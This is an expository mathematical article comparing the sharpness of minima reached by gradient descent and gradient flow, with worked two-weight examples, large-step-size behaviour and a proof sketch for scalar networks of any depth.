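# The sharpness of gradient flow solutions compared with that of gradient descent with finite step sizes

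## Gradient flow, gradient descent and sharpness

Gradient descent (GD) and gradient flow (GF) are procedures for minimising a function by moving in the direction of steepest descent. GD takes steps of finite size, and GF follows the smooth path that those steps approach as their size shrinks to zero. In machine learning, the function is the training loss, which measures how badly a model fits its training data. For large models, both procedures can often reduce the loss to zero.

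Gradient flow (GF) and gradient descent (GD) often reach zero loss at different points, even from the same starting weights. GD with a fairly large step size usually ends at the point with lower sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss). Theorists often study GF in place of GD because a differential equation is easier to analyze than a sequence of discrete steps. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, warn that this substitution can give wrong predictions about where training ends. The size of the error depends on the step size, the starting point and the model.

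### The two procedures

Let w be the list of all the model's weights and L(w) the loss. A common choice is the squared loss, half the squared difference between the model's output and the target, averaged over the training examples. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of first derivatives of L, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. GD repeats the update

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η is the step size, or learning rate. Each update uses the whole training set, whereas most practical training estimates the gradient from a random sample. GF follows the differential equation

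dw/dt = −∇L(w).

For a very small η, GD after t/η steps is close to the point that GF reaches at time t. The loss never rises along GF, because the chain rule gives dL/dt = ∇L · dw/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ 0 (see the start of the tutorial *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025). Under GD the loss can rise, because a finite step can overshoot the bottom of a valley and land higher on the other side.

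With one weight, the curvature of the loss is its second derivative. With many weights, there is a second derivative for every pair of weights, and these form a square matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The sharpness at w, written λ(w), is the largest eigenvalue. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use the word only in this sense in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. Others have used it for several quantities that they hoped would predict performance on new data, but Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness predicts this.

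### Where the threshold 2/η comes from

Take a loss with one weight and constant curvature λ, so that L(w) = ½λ(w − w*)² with its minimum at w*. The gradient is λ(w − w*), and one GD step turns the error w − w* into

(1 − ηλ)(w − w*).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, so the error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. If η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 5, the factor is 0.5 and the error halves at each step. At 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps across the minimum at each step but lands half as far away. At 25, the factor is −1.5, so the weight still jumps across the minimum but lands 1.5 times as far away each time.

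On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, the error of gradient flow at time t is e^(−λt) times its starting value, so it goes to zero for every positive λ. Higher curvature only speeds up convergence. Gradient flow follows a continuous path and cannot overshoot, so it can settle at a minimum of any sharpness, while gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at one sharper than 2/η.

A quadratic loss with many weights separates along the eigenvectors of its Hessian, so the one-weight calculation applies to each direction separately. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the factor in the steep direction is −0.8 and GD converges. At η = 0.11 it is −1.2, so GD diverges in that direction while still converging in the shallow one. A single eigenvalue above 2/η makes GD diverge, which is why the analysis focuses on the largest one.

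The threshold 2/η also determines whether the loss is guaranteed to fall. For any smooth loss, a Taylor expansion shows that one GD step lowers L by at least η‖∇L‖²(1 − ηM/2), where M is an upper bound on the curvature between the old point and the new one. The loss therefore falls if M < 2/η and the gradient is nonzero. If M > 2/η, the loss may increase.

Near a minimum, a neural network's loss is approximately quadratic, so a GD run that comes close to a minimum with sharpness above 2/η moves away again. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) proves that, under technical conditions and for almost all starting points, GD does not converge to a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) with sharpness above 2/η, even where such points form a continuum. The set of exceptions has zero volume and includes starting points exactly on a sharp minimum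 and those from which a step happens to land exactly on one. If η is so large that every minimum is too sharp, GD cannot converge to any of them except from such starting points. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) proves that, for the networks it covers, there is a critical step size above which the starting points from which GD reaches a minimum have zero volume.

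When GD leaves a minimum that is too sharp for its step size, it diverges on a pure quadratic, because the curvature is the same everywhere, but on a loss with flatter minima nearby it can move to one of those. Gan (2026) proves in *Product-Stability* that this happens for a family of losses that depend on the product of two weights, given a condition on the derivatives of the loss at its minimum. GD starts next to a minimum with sharpness slightly above 2/η, moves away from it, oscillates, drifts towards flatter regions and converges with a sharpness just below 2/η.

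### Why equally good minima differ in sharpness

This escape is possible only if the loss has minima of many different sharpnesses, as it does for overparameterised models, which have more weights than training examples. If the model has a single output, each training example imposes one equation on the weights. Cooper (2018) showed in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that with n weights and d < n examples, the zero-loss points usually form a surface of dimension n − d rather than isolated points.

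The smallest case has two weights, a and b, and one example with input 1 and target 1. The output is ab and the loss is ½(ab − 1)², so every pair on the hyperbola ab = 1 fits perfectly. Starting from a = b = 1, multiplying one weight by k and dividing the other by k keeps the loss at zero but changes the sharpness. Beneventano and Woodworth, who treat a more general version in which a and b are vectors, show that the sharpness at a minimum equals the squared size of a plus the squared size of b. Here that is k² + 1/k², which gives 2 for k = 1, about 9.1 for k = 3 and about 100 for k = 10. At the point (10, 0.1), the large weight multiplies any change in the small one by 10, so a nudge of δ to the small weight changes the output by 10δ and raises the loss by 50δ², a curvature of 100.

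With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (3, 1/3). Gradient flow can end at either point, depending on where it starts.

The same is true of larger networks. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, take any minimum of a deep linear network (layers of matrices with no nonlinearity between them), multiply one matrix by a constant and divide another by it. The network still computes the same function, but its sharpness grows without limit as the constant grows. Rescaling can't lower the sharpness indefinitely, because sharpness has a positive lower bound, which is 2 in the two-weight example. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, had earlier used the same rescaling on rectifier networks. The units in these networks pass on positive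 inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so multiplying a unit's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.

Dinh and colleagues argued that flatness, as usually measured, cannot by itself explain good performance on new data, because rescaling a network's weights can change its flatness without changing its predictions. Their objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the stability argument, because gradient descent updates the weights, and whether its steps overshoot depends on the curvature in weight space.

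Sharpness values also depend on how a paper scales the loss. Some papers include a factor of one half in the squared loss, and dropping it doubles the loss, its gradient, its Hessian and therefore the sharpness. The minimum at (1, 1) has sharpness 2 with the half and 4 without. Beneventano and Woodworth include the half and Marion and Chizat do not, so Marion and Chizat's values need halving before a comparison. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, include the half and also divide by the number of training examples; summing instead of averaging would multiply the sharpness by that number. The rule "no sharper than 2/η" holds under every convention, but the same η gives a different run, because GD with step size η on the loss without the half takes exactly the same steps as GD with step size 2η on the loss with it. The product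 of step size and sharpness is the same in both, so it is safer to compare across papers.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues tracked sharpness during full-batch training and named two regularities. Progressive sharpening is the tendency of sharpness to rise during training while it is below 2/η. If sharpness reaches 2/η, training enters the edge of stability, where sharpness stops rising and hovers at or just above 2/η, and the loss fluctuates in the short term but falls in the long term.

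Until sharpness reaches 2/η, GD stays close to the GF path on many of the networks tested, though not on the deep linear network or the Transformer. Where GD does stay close, the highest sharpness along the GF path, λ_max, can be used to predict its behavior. If η < 2/λ_max, GD follows the flow all the way and ends at nearly the same point. With a larger η, it follows the flow only until the sharpness reaches 2/η, then departs. Yoo and colleagues make the same prediction from the sharpness at the end of the flow, which equals λ_max when sharpness rises throughout, as it usually does with squared loss. With cross-entropy, sharpness typically drops late in training, so the prediction should use the peak.

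### The gradient flow solution and its sharpness

Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, introduced a quantity that links the two procedures. From any weights w, run GF until it converges. The end point is the gradient flow solution of w, and the sharpness there is the GFS sharpness of w, or φ(w). It is a property of the current weights, but its value is the curvature at a place that training has not reached and may never reach. (Cohen and colleagues use "gradient flow solution at time t" for a point along the path, which is a different thing.)

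All points on one GF path share an end point, so φ stays constant along the path. A GD step moves in a straight line where the path curves, so it usually lands on a neighbouring path with a different end point. A change in φ from one GD step to the next therefore measures how the finite step size affects the eventual solution, separately from the progress GF would have made anyway. Simple models have a formula for the end point, but for a realistic network, computing φ takes much more computation because the flow must be simulated to convergence from each set of weights.

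Kreisler and colleagues point out two links between φ and ordinary sharpness. First, when GD converges, λ and φ become equal, since GF started next to a minimum hardly moves. Second, if η is cut to nearly zero in the middle of a run, the rest of training is approximately GF from the current weights, so the final sharpness is approximately φ at the moment of the cut. If φ falls during the large-step phase, a longer phase therefore gives a flatter final network. Cohen and colleagues ran a milder version of this experiment. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness hovered near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness, which the larger step had been holding down, began to climb at once and stopped only when GD was back at its edge of stability, now at 300.

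### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The claim that gradient descent reduces sharpness is often true if it means that GD ends at a less sharp point than GF from the same start, or that φ decreases along the GD path, but it is often false if it means that λ decreases along that path.

| | Place where the curvature is measured | Start of training | Typical course at a large step size | When GD converges |
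|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sharpness λ | current weights | often low | rises, then hovers near 2/η | sharpness of the GD end point |
| GFS sharpness φ | where GF would end from the current weights | sharpness of the GF end point | level at first, then falls | sharpness of the GD end point |

Comparing the sharpness of the GF and GD end points amounts to comparing the first and last values of φ in a single GD run. During the run, λ can rise while φ falls. In Kreisler and colleagues' experiments on image-classification networks, λ rose to 2/η from below while φ fell to it from above. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference explicitly for a linear network with three weights, where φ starts high and declines, while λ first rises and then fluctuates around 2/η with no downward trend. The end points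 in this model can differ greatly in sharpness. When the larger of the two input variances is 100 and η = 0.1, GF from certain starting points ends at a sharpness of at least 99, while GD (with a cap on the size of one weight) ends at no more than 20.

The threshold alone explains part of this. If the GF end point has sharpness above 2/η and GD converges, GD must have ended somewhere flatter, apart from the exceptional starting points. This argument needs no theory of neural networks, but it assumes that GD converges, which is often the hard part to prove. The threshold does not determine what happens when the GF end point already has sharpness below 2/η. For two-layer linear networks with one input and one output, Beneventano and Woodworth prove that GD still ends flatter than GF within a stated range of step sizes, though the difference can be slight. The threshold also does not determine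 whether φ falls at every step or only over the run as a whole. Kreisler and colleagues prove that φ never rises in networks with one weight per layer, for a large set of starting points and step sizes. In their image networks, they occasionally saw a slight increase early in training.

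## A two-weight network worked by hand

Gradient flow and gradient descent can end at different minima even in a network with two weights, where a few lines of algebra are enough to compare them. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and training should bring the product ab to a positive target Φ. The loss is

L = ½(ab − Φ)².

When Φ = 1, the minima lie on the hyperbola ab = 1. Beneventano and Woodworth show that any regression with one input and one output reduces to this loss, with Φ equal to the least-squares slope and the loss rescaled by the mean squared input.

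Hand calculation gives exact answers for this network. One example is enough to refute a general claim about gradient descent, but it cannot show that larger networks behave the same way. In this model, the loss depends on the weights only through their product, and all minima compute the same function.

### Where gradient flow ends

The residual is ε = ab − Φ, and the gradient of L is (εb, εa). The second derivative is b² in a and a² in b, and the mixed one is ab + ε. At a minimum ε is zero, so the Hessian has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Multiplying it by the vector (b, a) gives (a² + b²)(b, a), so a² + b² is an eigenvalue. The other eigenvalue is 0, for the direction along the hyperbola, where the loss is constant. The sharpness at a minimum is therefore a² + b². For any other smooth loss l(ab), Gan gets the same expression multiplied by the second derivative of l.

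GF follows da/dt = −εb and db/dt = −εa. Let C = a² − b² be the imbalance between the weights. Its rate of change is

dC/dt = 2a(−εb) − 2b(−εa) = 0,

so GF conserves C. At the end point ab = Φ, and the identity (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b² gives the sharpness there:

φ = √(C² + 4Φ²).

This is the GFS sharpness of every point on the path. Its smallest value is 2Φ, at a balanced minimum with C = 0. When |C| is much larger than Φ, it is close to |C|.

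### What one step of gradient descent changes

A GD step replaces a by a − ηεb and b by b − ηεa. After squaring both and subtracting, the cross terms cancel and leave

C_new = C(1 − η²ε²).

This holds exactly for any step size. Because the target Φ is fixed, φ falls whenever |C| falls. If C is nonzero, this happens when 0 < η|ε| < √2, and at η|ε| = 1 a single step removes the imbalance entirely. When η|ε| is above √2, the factor 1 − η²ε² is below −1, so |C| and φ both grow.

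One GD step multiplies a + b by 1 − ηε and a − b by 1 + ηε, so it multiplies their product, C, by 1 − η²ε². If GF ran for a time η with ε held fixed, it would multiply a + b by e^(−ηε) and a − b by e^(ηε). These factors multiply to 1, so C would not change.

In the (a, b) plane, the curves of constant C are hyperbolas that cross the hyperbola of minima at right angles. GF follows one of these curves, which bends away from the origin. A GD step follows the tangent instead, so a short step lands on the side of the curve facing the origin, closer to the line a = b or a = −b. The next step therefore starts on a hyperbola that leads to a flatter minimum.

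Each step removes a fraction η²ε² of the imbalance. With a smaller η, the same progress takes proportionally more steps, so for small η the total fraction removed is roughly proportional to η.

### A start beside a minimum that is too sharp

With Φ = 1, a = 3 and b = 0.3, the product is 0.9, the residual is −0.1 and the loss is 0.005. Gradient flow preserves the imbalance, 9 − 0.09 = 8.91, so it converges to a ≈ 3.003 and b ≈ 0.333, where the sharpness is √(8.91² + 4) ≈ 9.13.

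To follow GD without tracking the weights themselves, let S = a² + b². Each step then applies three updates, with old values on the right-hand side:

ε ← ε[1 − ηS + η²ε(ε + Φ)]

S ← (1 + η²ε²)S − 4ηε(ε + Φ)

C ← (1 − η²ε²)C

At η = 0.1, the first GD step shrinks the residual to about an eleventh of its size, and C falls by about one part in ten thousand over the whole run. GD ends at sharpness 9.1308 and GF at 9.1317, both far below the threshold 2/η = 20.

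At η = 0.25 the threshold is 8, and the GF end point is too sharp for GD to converge to it. The first step multiplies the residual by −1.28, so GD overshoots and lands farther from the minima than it started.

| Step | Residual ε | Imbalance C | GFS sharpness φ | Sharpness λ at the current weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 8.91 | 9.13 | 9.07 |
| 5 | 0.338 | 8.82 | 9.04 | 9.32 |
| 10 | −0.873 | 7.98 | 8.23 | 8.05 |
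| 12 | −0.891 | 7.24 | 7.51 | 7.32 |
| 15 | 0.424 | 6.49 | 6.79 | 7.28 |
| 20 | −0.062 | 6.35 | 6.66 | 6.61 |
| limit | 0 | 6.35 | 6.66 | 6.66 |

GFS sharpness falls at every step, very slowly while the residual is small and then quickly. It drops below 8 at step 11. The residual is still about 0.88 then, and it keeps reducing the imbalance as it decays, so GD ends well below its threshold. GD starts with a GFS sharpness 1.13 above the threshold and ends 1.34 below it, the same pattern as in Gan's theorem.

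The loss peaks at about 0.40 at step 12, roughly eighty times its starting value, and doesn't fall below that starting value until step 19.

### Flattening far below the threshold

The threshold explains why GD had to leave the sharp minimum at η = 0.25. The formula for C also applies when the threshold plays no part, and in that case the size of the residual determines how much the solution flattens.

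If the weights start instead at a = 2 and b = −1, still with Φ = 1, the residual is −3 and C = 3, so GF ends at sharpness √13 ≈ 3.61. With η = 0.15 the stability threshold 2/η is 13.3, nearly four times as high, so GD would be stable at the minimum GF reaches. GD's first step has η|ε| = 0.45 and removes 20% of the imbalance C. Each later step removes less, and GD ends with C ≈ 2.27 and sharpness 3.03, about 16% below GF.

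Beneventano and Woodworth prove that GD ends at a flatter solution than GF for vectors a and b, with one pair of weights for each hidden unit. Each unit has its own imbalance C_i = a_i² − b_i². GF conserves every C_i, and a GD step multiplies them all by the same factor 1 − η²ε². The formula for φ still holds if we replace |C| with the product of the lengths of a + b and a − b.

Their Theorem 1 requires η to be smaller than both 1/(2|ε|) and 2/√(S² + 4Φ²), with ε and S taken at the start. Under these conditions the final imbalance of each unit satisfies

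|C_i(0)| · exp(−√η ε(0)²/Φ) < |C_i(∞)| < |C_i(0)| · exp(−η² Σ ε(t)²),

where the sum runs over all steps. For the start at (2, −1) with η = 0.15, the bounds are 0.09 and 2.33, and the true value is 2.27. The start at (3, 0.3) allows step sizes up to about 0.215, so the theorem covers η = 0.1 but not 0.25.

The upper bound is correct and follows from the update for C and the inequality 1 − x < e^(−x). The lower bound is wrong as printed, and the latest revision, dated 21 January 2025, still has the √η in its exponent. A change of units shows the problem. If we multiply both weights by s and Φ by s², and divide η by s², GD traces the same path scaled by s and C(∞)/C(0) stays the same, but the printed exponent grows by a factor of s.

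A numerical example confirms this, with a = 0.2, b = 0.1, Φ = 0.01 and η = 30, which is within the theorem's limit of about 37. The first step reduces C to 91% of its initial value, and C only shrinks afterwards, but the printed bound requires more than 94.7% to remain. Replacing √η with η makes the exponent independent of the units, and the bound then holds in this example, though one example does not prove the corrected version. The √η comes from an earlier estimate in the proof, a lower bound on the imbalance when ab turns positive. This error does not affect the claim that GD ends with less imbalance than GF, which needs only the update for C and a residual that stays small enough.

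### The price of flattening in speed

For the same range of step sizes, Beneventano and Woodworth prove that GD converges linearly, meaning that the residual eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. Wang, Chen, Zhao and Tao had earlier proved convergence for step sizes up to about 4/sharpness, but without a rate. The new bound on the number of steps needed to bring the loss below δ grows like log(1/δ), and it also grows as η approaches zero or the upper limit of the range. Slightly above that limit, GD can still converge, but it may go through a long phase in which the residual decays only like 1/t.

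The proof is hardest when ab starts negative. The path to the minima then passes near the origin, a saddle where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum. Crossing this region could take very long, because each step multiplies the residual by roughly 1 − ηS and S is small near the origin. The imbalance C prevents this, since S = a² + b² can never be smaller than |a² − b²|. Each GD step changes ab by an amount proportional to η but shrinks C by only a fraction of order η², so ab becomes positive before the imbalance becomes negligible. GD converges to the saddle only if it starts with a = −b exactly or a step happens to land there.

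The imbalance therefore makes the final minimum sharp and keeps convergence fast. If early steps remove much of it, convergence slows, which keeps the residual large for longer, increases Σε², and removes more imbalance. Beneventano and Woodworth call this a trade-off between speed and regularization, and suggest that training at the edge of stability may flatten networks by delaying convergence. The two runs from (3, 0.3) are consistent with this. The run with η = 0.1 nearly converges in two steps and causes no flattening, while the run with η = 0.25 takes about twenty steps and causes considerable flattening.

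Their simulations, with Φ = 1 and a range of step sizes and starting scales, show the same inverse relation, except that the results become chaotic once η exceeds 1/|ε|.

### Near the largest step that still converges

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, study the same loss in that chaotic range. They derive the exact largest step size from which GD converges for almost every start:

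η* = min{ 1/Φ, 8 / (S + √(S² − 16Φε)) },

with S and ε taken at the start. Below η* GD reaches a minimum, and above it GD reaches none. The limit 1/Φ arises because the flattest minimum has sharpness 2Φ, so for a larger η even that one is unstable. Next to a minimum of sharpness s, the second term is 4/s, which is twice the step size at which the minimum becomes unstable. Between 2/s and 4/s, GD leaves the sharp minimum and finds another (if η is also below 1/Φ).

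For a = 3 and b = 0.3, η* is about 0.438. Running the updates at several step sizes up to that value gives these results:

| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Largest η\|ε\| during the run | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.01 | 9.13 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.02 | 9.12 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.22 | 6.66 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 1.53 | 4.27 |
| 0.42 | 4.76 | 1.82 | 2.78 |
| 0.43 | 4.65 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| 0.435 | 4.60 | 1.95 | 2.16 |
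| 0.437 | 4.58 | 1.96 | 3.52 |

In this table, a larger step gives a flatter end point up to η = 0.43, where GD converges almost exactly to the flattest minimum. Above 0.43 the trend reverses. From η = 0.40 on, η|ε| exceeds √2 at some point in the run, so GFS sharpness no longer falls at every step. At η = 0.40 it falls from 9.13 to 4.41 in four steps and then jumps to 5.67, which is above the threshold of 5, so GD moves away a second time before it settles at 4.27. By then b has become the larger weight. The trade-off between speed and flattening also no longer holds, since the run at η = 0.43 reaches an almost balanced point in seven steps.

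Liang and Montúfar prove that this irregularity persists at every scale. For a fixed η below 1/Φ, the starts from which GD converges fill a region with a smooth boundary, apart from a set of zero volume. Any ball centered on that boundary, however small, contains a positive-volume set of starts that end in any given interval of sharpness values between 2Φ and 2/η. Near the boundary, specifying the start more precisely therefore doesn't narrow the prediction of the final sharpness beyond the range from 2Φ to 2/η. The ball also contains a zero-volume set of starts that lead to arbitrarily sharp minima or to the saddle.

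This happens because a large GD step folds the weight space. Several points can land in the same place after one step, and near the boundary the map covers its own region three times. Repeated stretching and folding separates trajectories that start close together. Liang and Montúfar measure this with topological entropy, the exponential growth rate of the number of distinguishable trajectories as the trajectories get longer. They prove it is at least log 3, so the number grows at least about threefold with each step.

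They conclude that near the largest converging step GD has no simple preference for flat, balanced or small-norm minima. The final sharpness is still at most 2/η. If training starts next to a sharp minimum and η is close to 4/s, this cap is close to s/2, so GD ends at no more than about half the sharpness that GF reaches.

When training starts far from the minima, the cap can be much too loose to guarantee an advantage over GF. Take a = 3.1, b = 3 and Φ = 1. The weights are nearly balanced, so GF ends at sharpness 2.09, close to the minimum possible value of 2. But the initial residual is 8.3, and GD with η = 0.23 (just below its limit of 0.241) has η|ε| = 1.91 at the first step and 1.53 at the second. Both steps increase the imbalance, and GD ends at sharpness 2.86. So GD can end at a sharper minimum than GF from the same start, even in this network. Beneventano and Woodworth's theorem excludes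 such cases by requiring η|ε| < ½ at the start.

*Flatland* (2026) gives a more favorable result for large steps. It finds that GD with the largest converging step sizes often reaches regions where the sharpness is at its global minimum. This is compatible with Liang and Montúfar's theorem, which establishes which values of sharpness occur near the boundary but not how frequently each one occurs. They name the distribution over minima as an open question. In the small table above, three of the four runs with the largest step sizes end with sharpness below 3, which is weak evidence either way.

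When η exceeds 1/Φ, no minimum is stable, but GD becomes orderly again, at least just past that value. Chen and Bruna (2023) proved that GD on this loss drives a − b to zero for such step sizes. MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, find similar behavior for overparameterized least squares, with three regimes. Below a critical step size, GD is unstable for a finite time, then converges linearly to a minimum that is not quite the flattest, as in the run at η = 0.25. At the critical size, it approaches the flattest minimum, but only at a power-law rate. Above it, GD ends up alternating between two points on either side of the flattest minimum.

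Fractals appear when the loss includes a penalty on large weights, (ρ/2)(a² + b²). For ρ < Φ this leaves only two minima, both balanced and equally sharp, so the result concerns whether GD converges and to which minimum, not how flat that minimum is. Liang and Montúfar prove that, for moderate ρ, the boundary between converging and diverging starts is self-similar: after a symmetry is removed, it consists of three smaller copies of itself. In one example they estimate its dimension at 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. At that dimension, knowing the start ten times more precisely makes wrong predictions of convergence only about 5.6 times less common. When the step size is less than roughly half the largest safe size, GD reliably goes to the nearer minimum.

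Liang and Montúfar also checked whether the unpredictability appears outside this model by training a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of the CIFAR-10 image set. They kept the starting weights fixed and varied only the step size η. Over a range of moderately large steps, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. At still larger steps, it scattered over almost all values below 2/η. The experiment suggests that the unpredictability also occurs in such networks, but Liang and Montúfar proved it only for matrix factorization from special starting points.

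## The proof for scalar networks of any depth

A network with two weights has a single imbalance, and one formula gives its value after each GD step. A deeper network has an imbalance for every pair of layers, the imbalances shrink at different rates, and φ depends on all of them. Kreisler and colleagues proved that φ still never rises in scalar networks of any depth, for a large set of starting points. If GD converges from one of these points, it therefore ends at a minimum no sharper than GF's. A second theorem gives conditions under which GD ends only slightly below 2/η.

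### Sharpness and imbalance with many weights

A scalar network of depth D multiplies its input by the weights w₁, …, w_D in turn. Write p for the product of the weights. The target is 1 (any other positive target reduces to this one if the weights and the step size are rescaled), the residual is ε = p − 1, and the loss is

L = ½(p − 1)².

The derivative of p with respect to w_i is p/w_i, so a GD step is

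w_i ← w_i − ηεp/w_i.

At a minimum, where p = 1, the Hessian has the entry 1/(w_i w_j) in row i and column j. A matrix of this form has only one nonzero eigenvalue, the sum of its diagonal entries, so the sharpness there is

1/w₁² + 1/w₂² + … + 1/w_D².

These D terms multiply to 1, so their sum is at least D, and it equals D only when every weight has size 1. The flattest minimum therefore has sharpness D, and a minimum with sharpness below 2/η exists only if η < 2/D. Small weights contribute the most to the sum. For example, the minimum (2, 1, ½) has sharpness 5.25, and the weight ½ contributes 4 of it. With two weights the sum is a² + b², as before, because ab = 1.

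Each pair of layers has an imbalance C_ij = w_i² − w_j². The two-weight calculation carries over: the terms of order η cancel in the difference of two squared weights, so GF conserves every imbalance, and a GD step gives

C_ij ← C_ij(1 − r_ij), with r_ij = η²ε²p²/(w_i²w_j²).

The ratio p/(w_i w_j) is the product of all the other weights. A two-layer network has no other weights, so r is η²ε², the factor from the two-weight calculation. In a deeper network, r is largest for the two smallest weights. Near the minimum (2, 1, ½), for example, r is 4η²ε² for the pair (1, ½) but only η²ε²/4 for the pair (2, 1), so GD evens out the first pair sixteen times faster than the second.

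For D > 2, φ generally has no simple formula like the square root in the two-weight case. GF ends at the point with the same imbalances as the current weights and a product of 1, and finding that point means solving a polynomial equation of degree D.

### The starting points that the theorem covers

GD diverges from some starts, so any theorem has to restrict them. Kreisler and colleagues fix η and define a set S of allowed weights. A point w belongs to S if there is a number B > 1 such that:

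1. The product satisfies 0 < p(w) < B.
2. For every point w′ that has the same GF end point as w and a product between 0 and B, one GD step from w′ again gives a product between 0 and B.
3. φ(w) ≤ 2√2/η.

The second condition, the important one, rules out paths on which a step from a large product would drive a weight through zero, or a step from a small product would overshoot by too much. The third condition allows GFS sharpness up to about 1.41 times the stability threshold, so S contains many starting points whose GF end point is too sharp for GD.

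On the GF path through w, let B⁻ be the largest product that one GD step can produce from points with product at most 1, and let B⁺ be the smallest product above 1 from which one GD step lands exactly on zero. Any B with B⁻ < B ≤ B⁺ is suitable, so one can test whether a suitable B exists by checking whether B⁻ < B⁺.

For a depth-four network with weights in equal pairs (x, x, y, y) and η = 0.2, the threshold is 10 and the cap on φ is 14.1. On the path with φ = 10, B⁻ is about 1.18 and B⁺ is about 2.0, so every point on that path with a product between 0 and 2.0 is in S. On the path with φ = 13, the upper limit on the product is about 1.77.

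Kreisler and colleagues note that S is non-empty whenever some minimum has sharpness below 2/η. S also grows as η shrinks, so lowering the step size during a run never takes GD out of S.

### Why GFS sharpness never rises

Kreisler and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that if GD starts in S, it stays in S and φ never increases. The proof that φ never increases has three steps.

**GD makes the weights less unbalanced.** One network is less unbalanced than another if, when the squared weights of each are sorted from largest to smallest, each gap between neighbours is no larger than the corresponding gap in the other. A GD step multiplies the imbalance C_ij by 1 − r_ij, so the imbalance cannot grow in size as long as r_ij is at most 2. If r_ij is between 1 and 2, the imbalance changes sign and the two weights swap places in the order. Within S, r_ij is at most 2 for the two smallest weights and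 at most 1 for every other pair, so only the two smallest weights can swap, and no gap grows.

The cap on φ comes from this step. When p ≤ 1, the residual is at most 1 in absolute value, and for the two smallest weights r ≤ η²/(w_i²w_j²), with the weights taken at the GF end point. Since 1/w_i² and 1/w_j² are two terms of a sum equal to φ, their product is at most (φ/2)². Hence r ≤ η²φ²/4, which is at most 2 exactly when φ ≤ 2√2/η. When p > 1, the second condition ensures that no weight changes sign, so ηεp/w_i² < 1 for every weight. Each r_ij is a product of two such numbers, so it is also below 1.

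Gradient flow (GF) preserves the gaps, so the end point it reaches from the new weights has gaps no larger than those of the end point it reaches from the old weights. The weights at both end points have product 1.

**When the product is the same, smaller gaps mean lower sharpness.** This step uses log majorisation, which compares the spread of two lists of positive numbers with equal products. List v log-majorises list u if v's largest entry is at least u's largest entry, the product of v's two largest entries is at least the product of u's two largest, and so on down the list. For example, (4, 1, ¼) log-majorises (2, 1, ½), which log-majorises (1, 1, 1).

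If two networks u and v have the same product of weights and u has smaller gaps, then u is less spread out, meaning that for every k, the product of its k largest weights is no greater than that of v. If this were false, there would be a first k at which the product for u was greater. The k-th largest weight of u would then be larger than that of v, and because the gaps of u are no larger, every later weight of u would be larger too. The whole product of u would therefore exceed that of v, which contradicts the assumption that the two are equal.

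A function is Schur-convex if it never decreases when its inputs become more spread out. Any convex function that is symmetric in its inputs is Schur-convex. If each weight is written as e^(x_i), the sharpness at a minimum is the sum of e^(−2x_i), which is convex and symmetric, so sharpness never decreases as the weights spread out. In the example, the three minima have sharpness 17.06, 5.25 and 3. Halving the small weight ½ raises its term from 4 to 16, while doubling the large weight 2 lowers its term only from ¼ to 1/16.

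Together the three steps give φ(new) ≤ φ(old). It remains to show that GD stays in S. The cap on φ still holds because φ has not risen, and the new product lies between 0 and B because the old weights satisfied the second condition. To show that the new weights also satisfy the second condition, take any point v on the new GF path with a product between 0 and B, and let u be the point on the old path with the same product. Then v is more balanced than u. If the product is above 1, a GD step shrinks every weight. The smallest weight after a step from u is positive, and the smallest weight after a step from v is at least as large, so the new product is positive and smaller than before. If the product is at most 1, a GD step enlarges every weight. The product after a step from u is below B, and the product after a step from v is no larger.

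Parts of this argument carry over to other models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) applies GFS sharpness and the balancing argument to the singular values (the stretch factors) of the layers in a deep linear network. For their three-weight network, Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on φ that both fall over time, so φ decreases almost monotonically.

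### How far below the threshold GD can end

The first theorem does not say where φ stops. In a run that converges, φ must drop below 2/η at some point, but it could in principle drop much further. Theorem 3.3 limits the remaining fall. Suppose that at some step the weights are in S and

φ = (2 − δ)/η with 0 < δ ≤ 0.4, and L ≤ δ²/200.

Then GD converges, φ never falls below (2/η)(1 − δ), and after k more steps the loss is at most 2(1 − δ)^(2k) times its value at that step.

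The condition on the loss means that the product is within δ/10 of its target. For example, with η = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, φ is 9.5 and the product must be between 0.99 and 1.01. The theorem then guarantees a final sharpness of at least 9. The proof gives a stronger lower bound of (2 − 1.15δ)/η, which is about 9.4 here.

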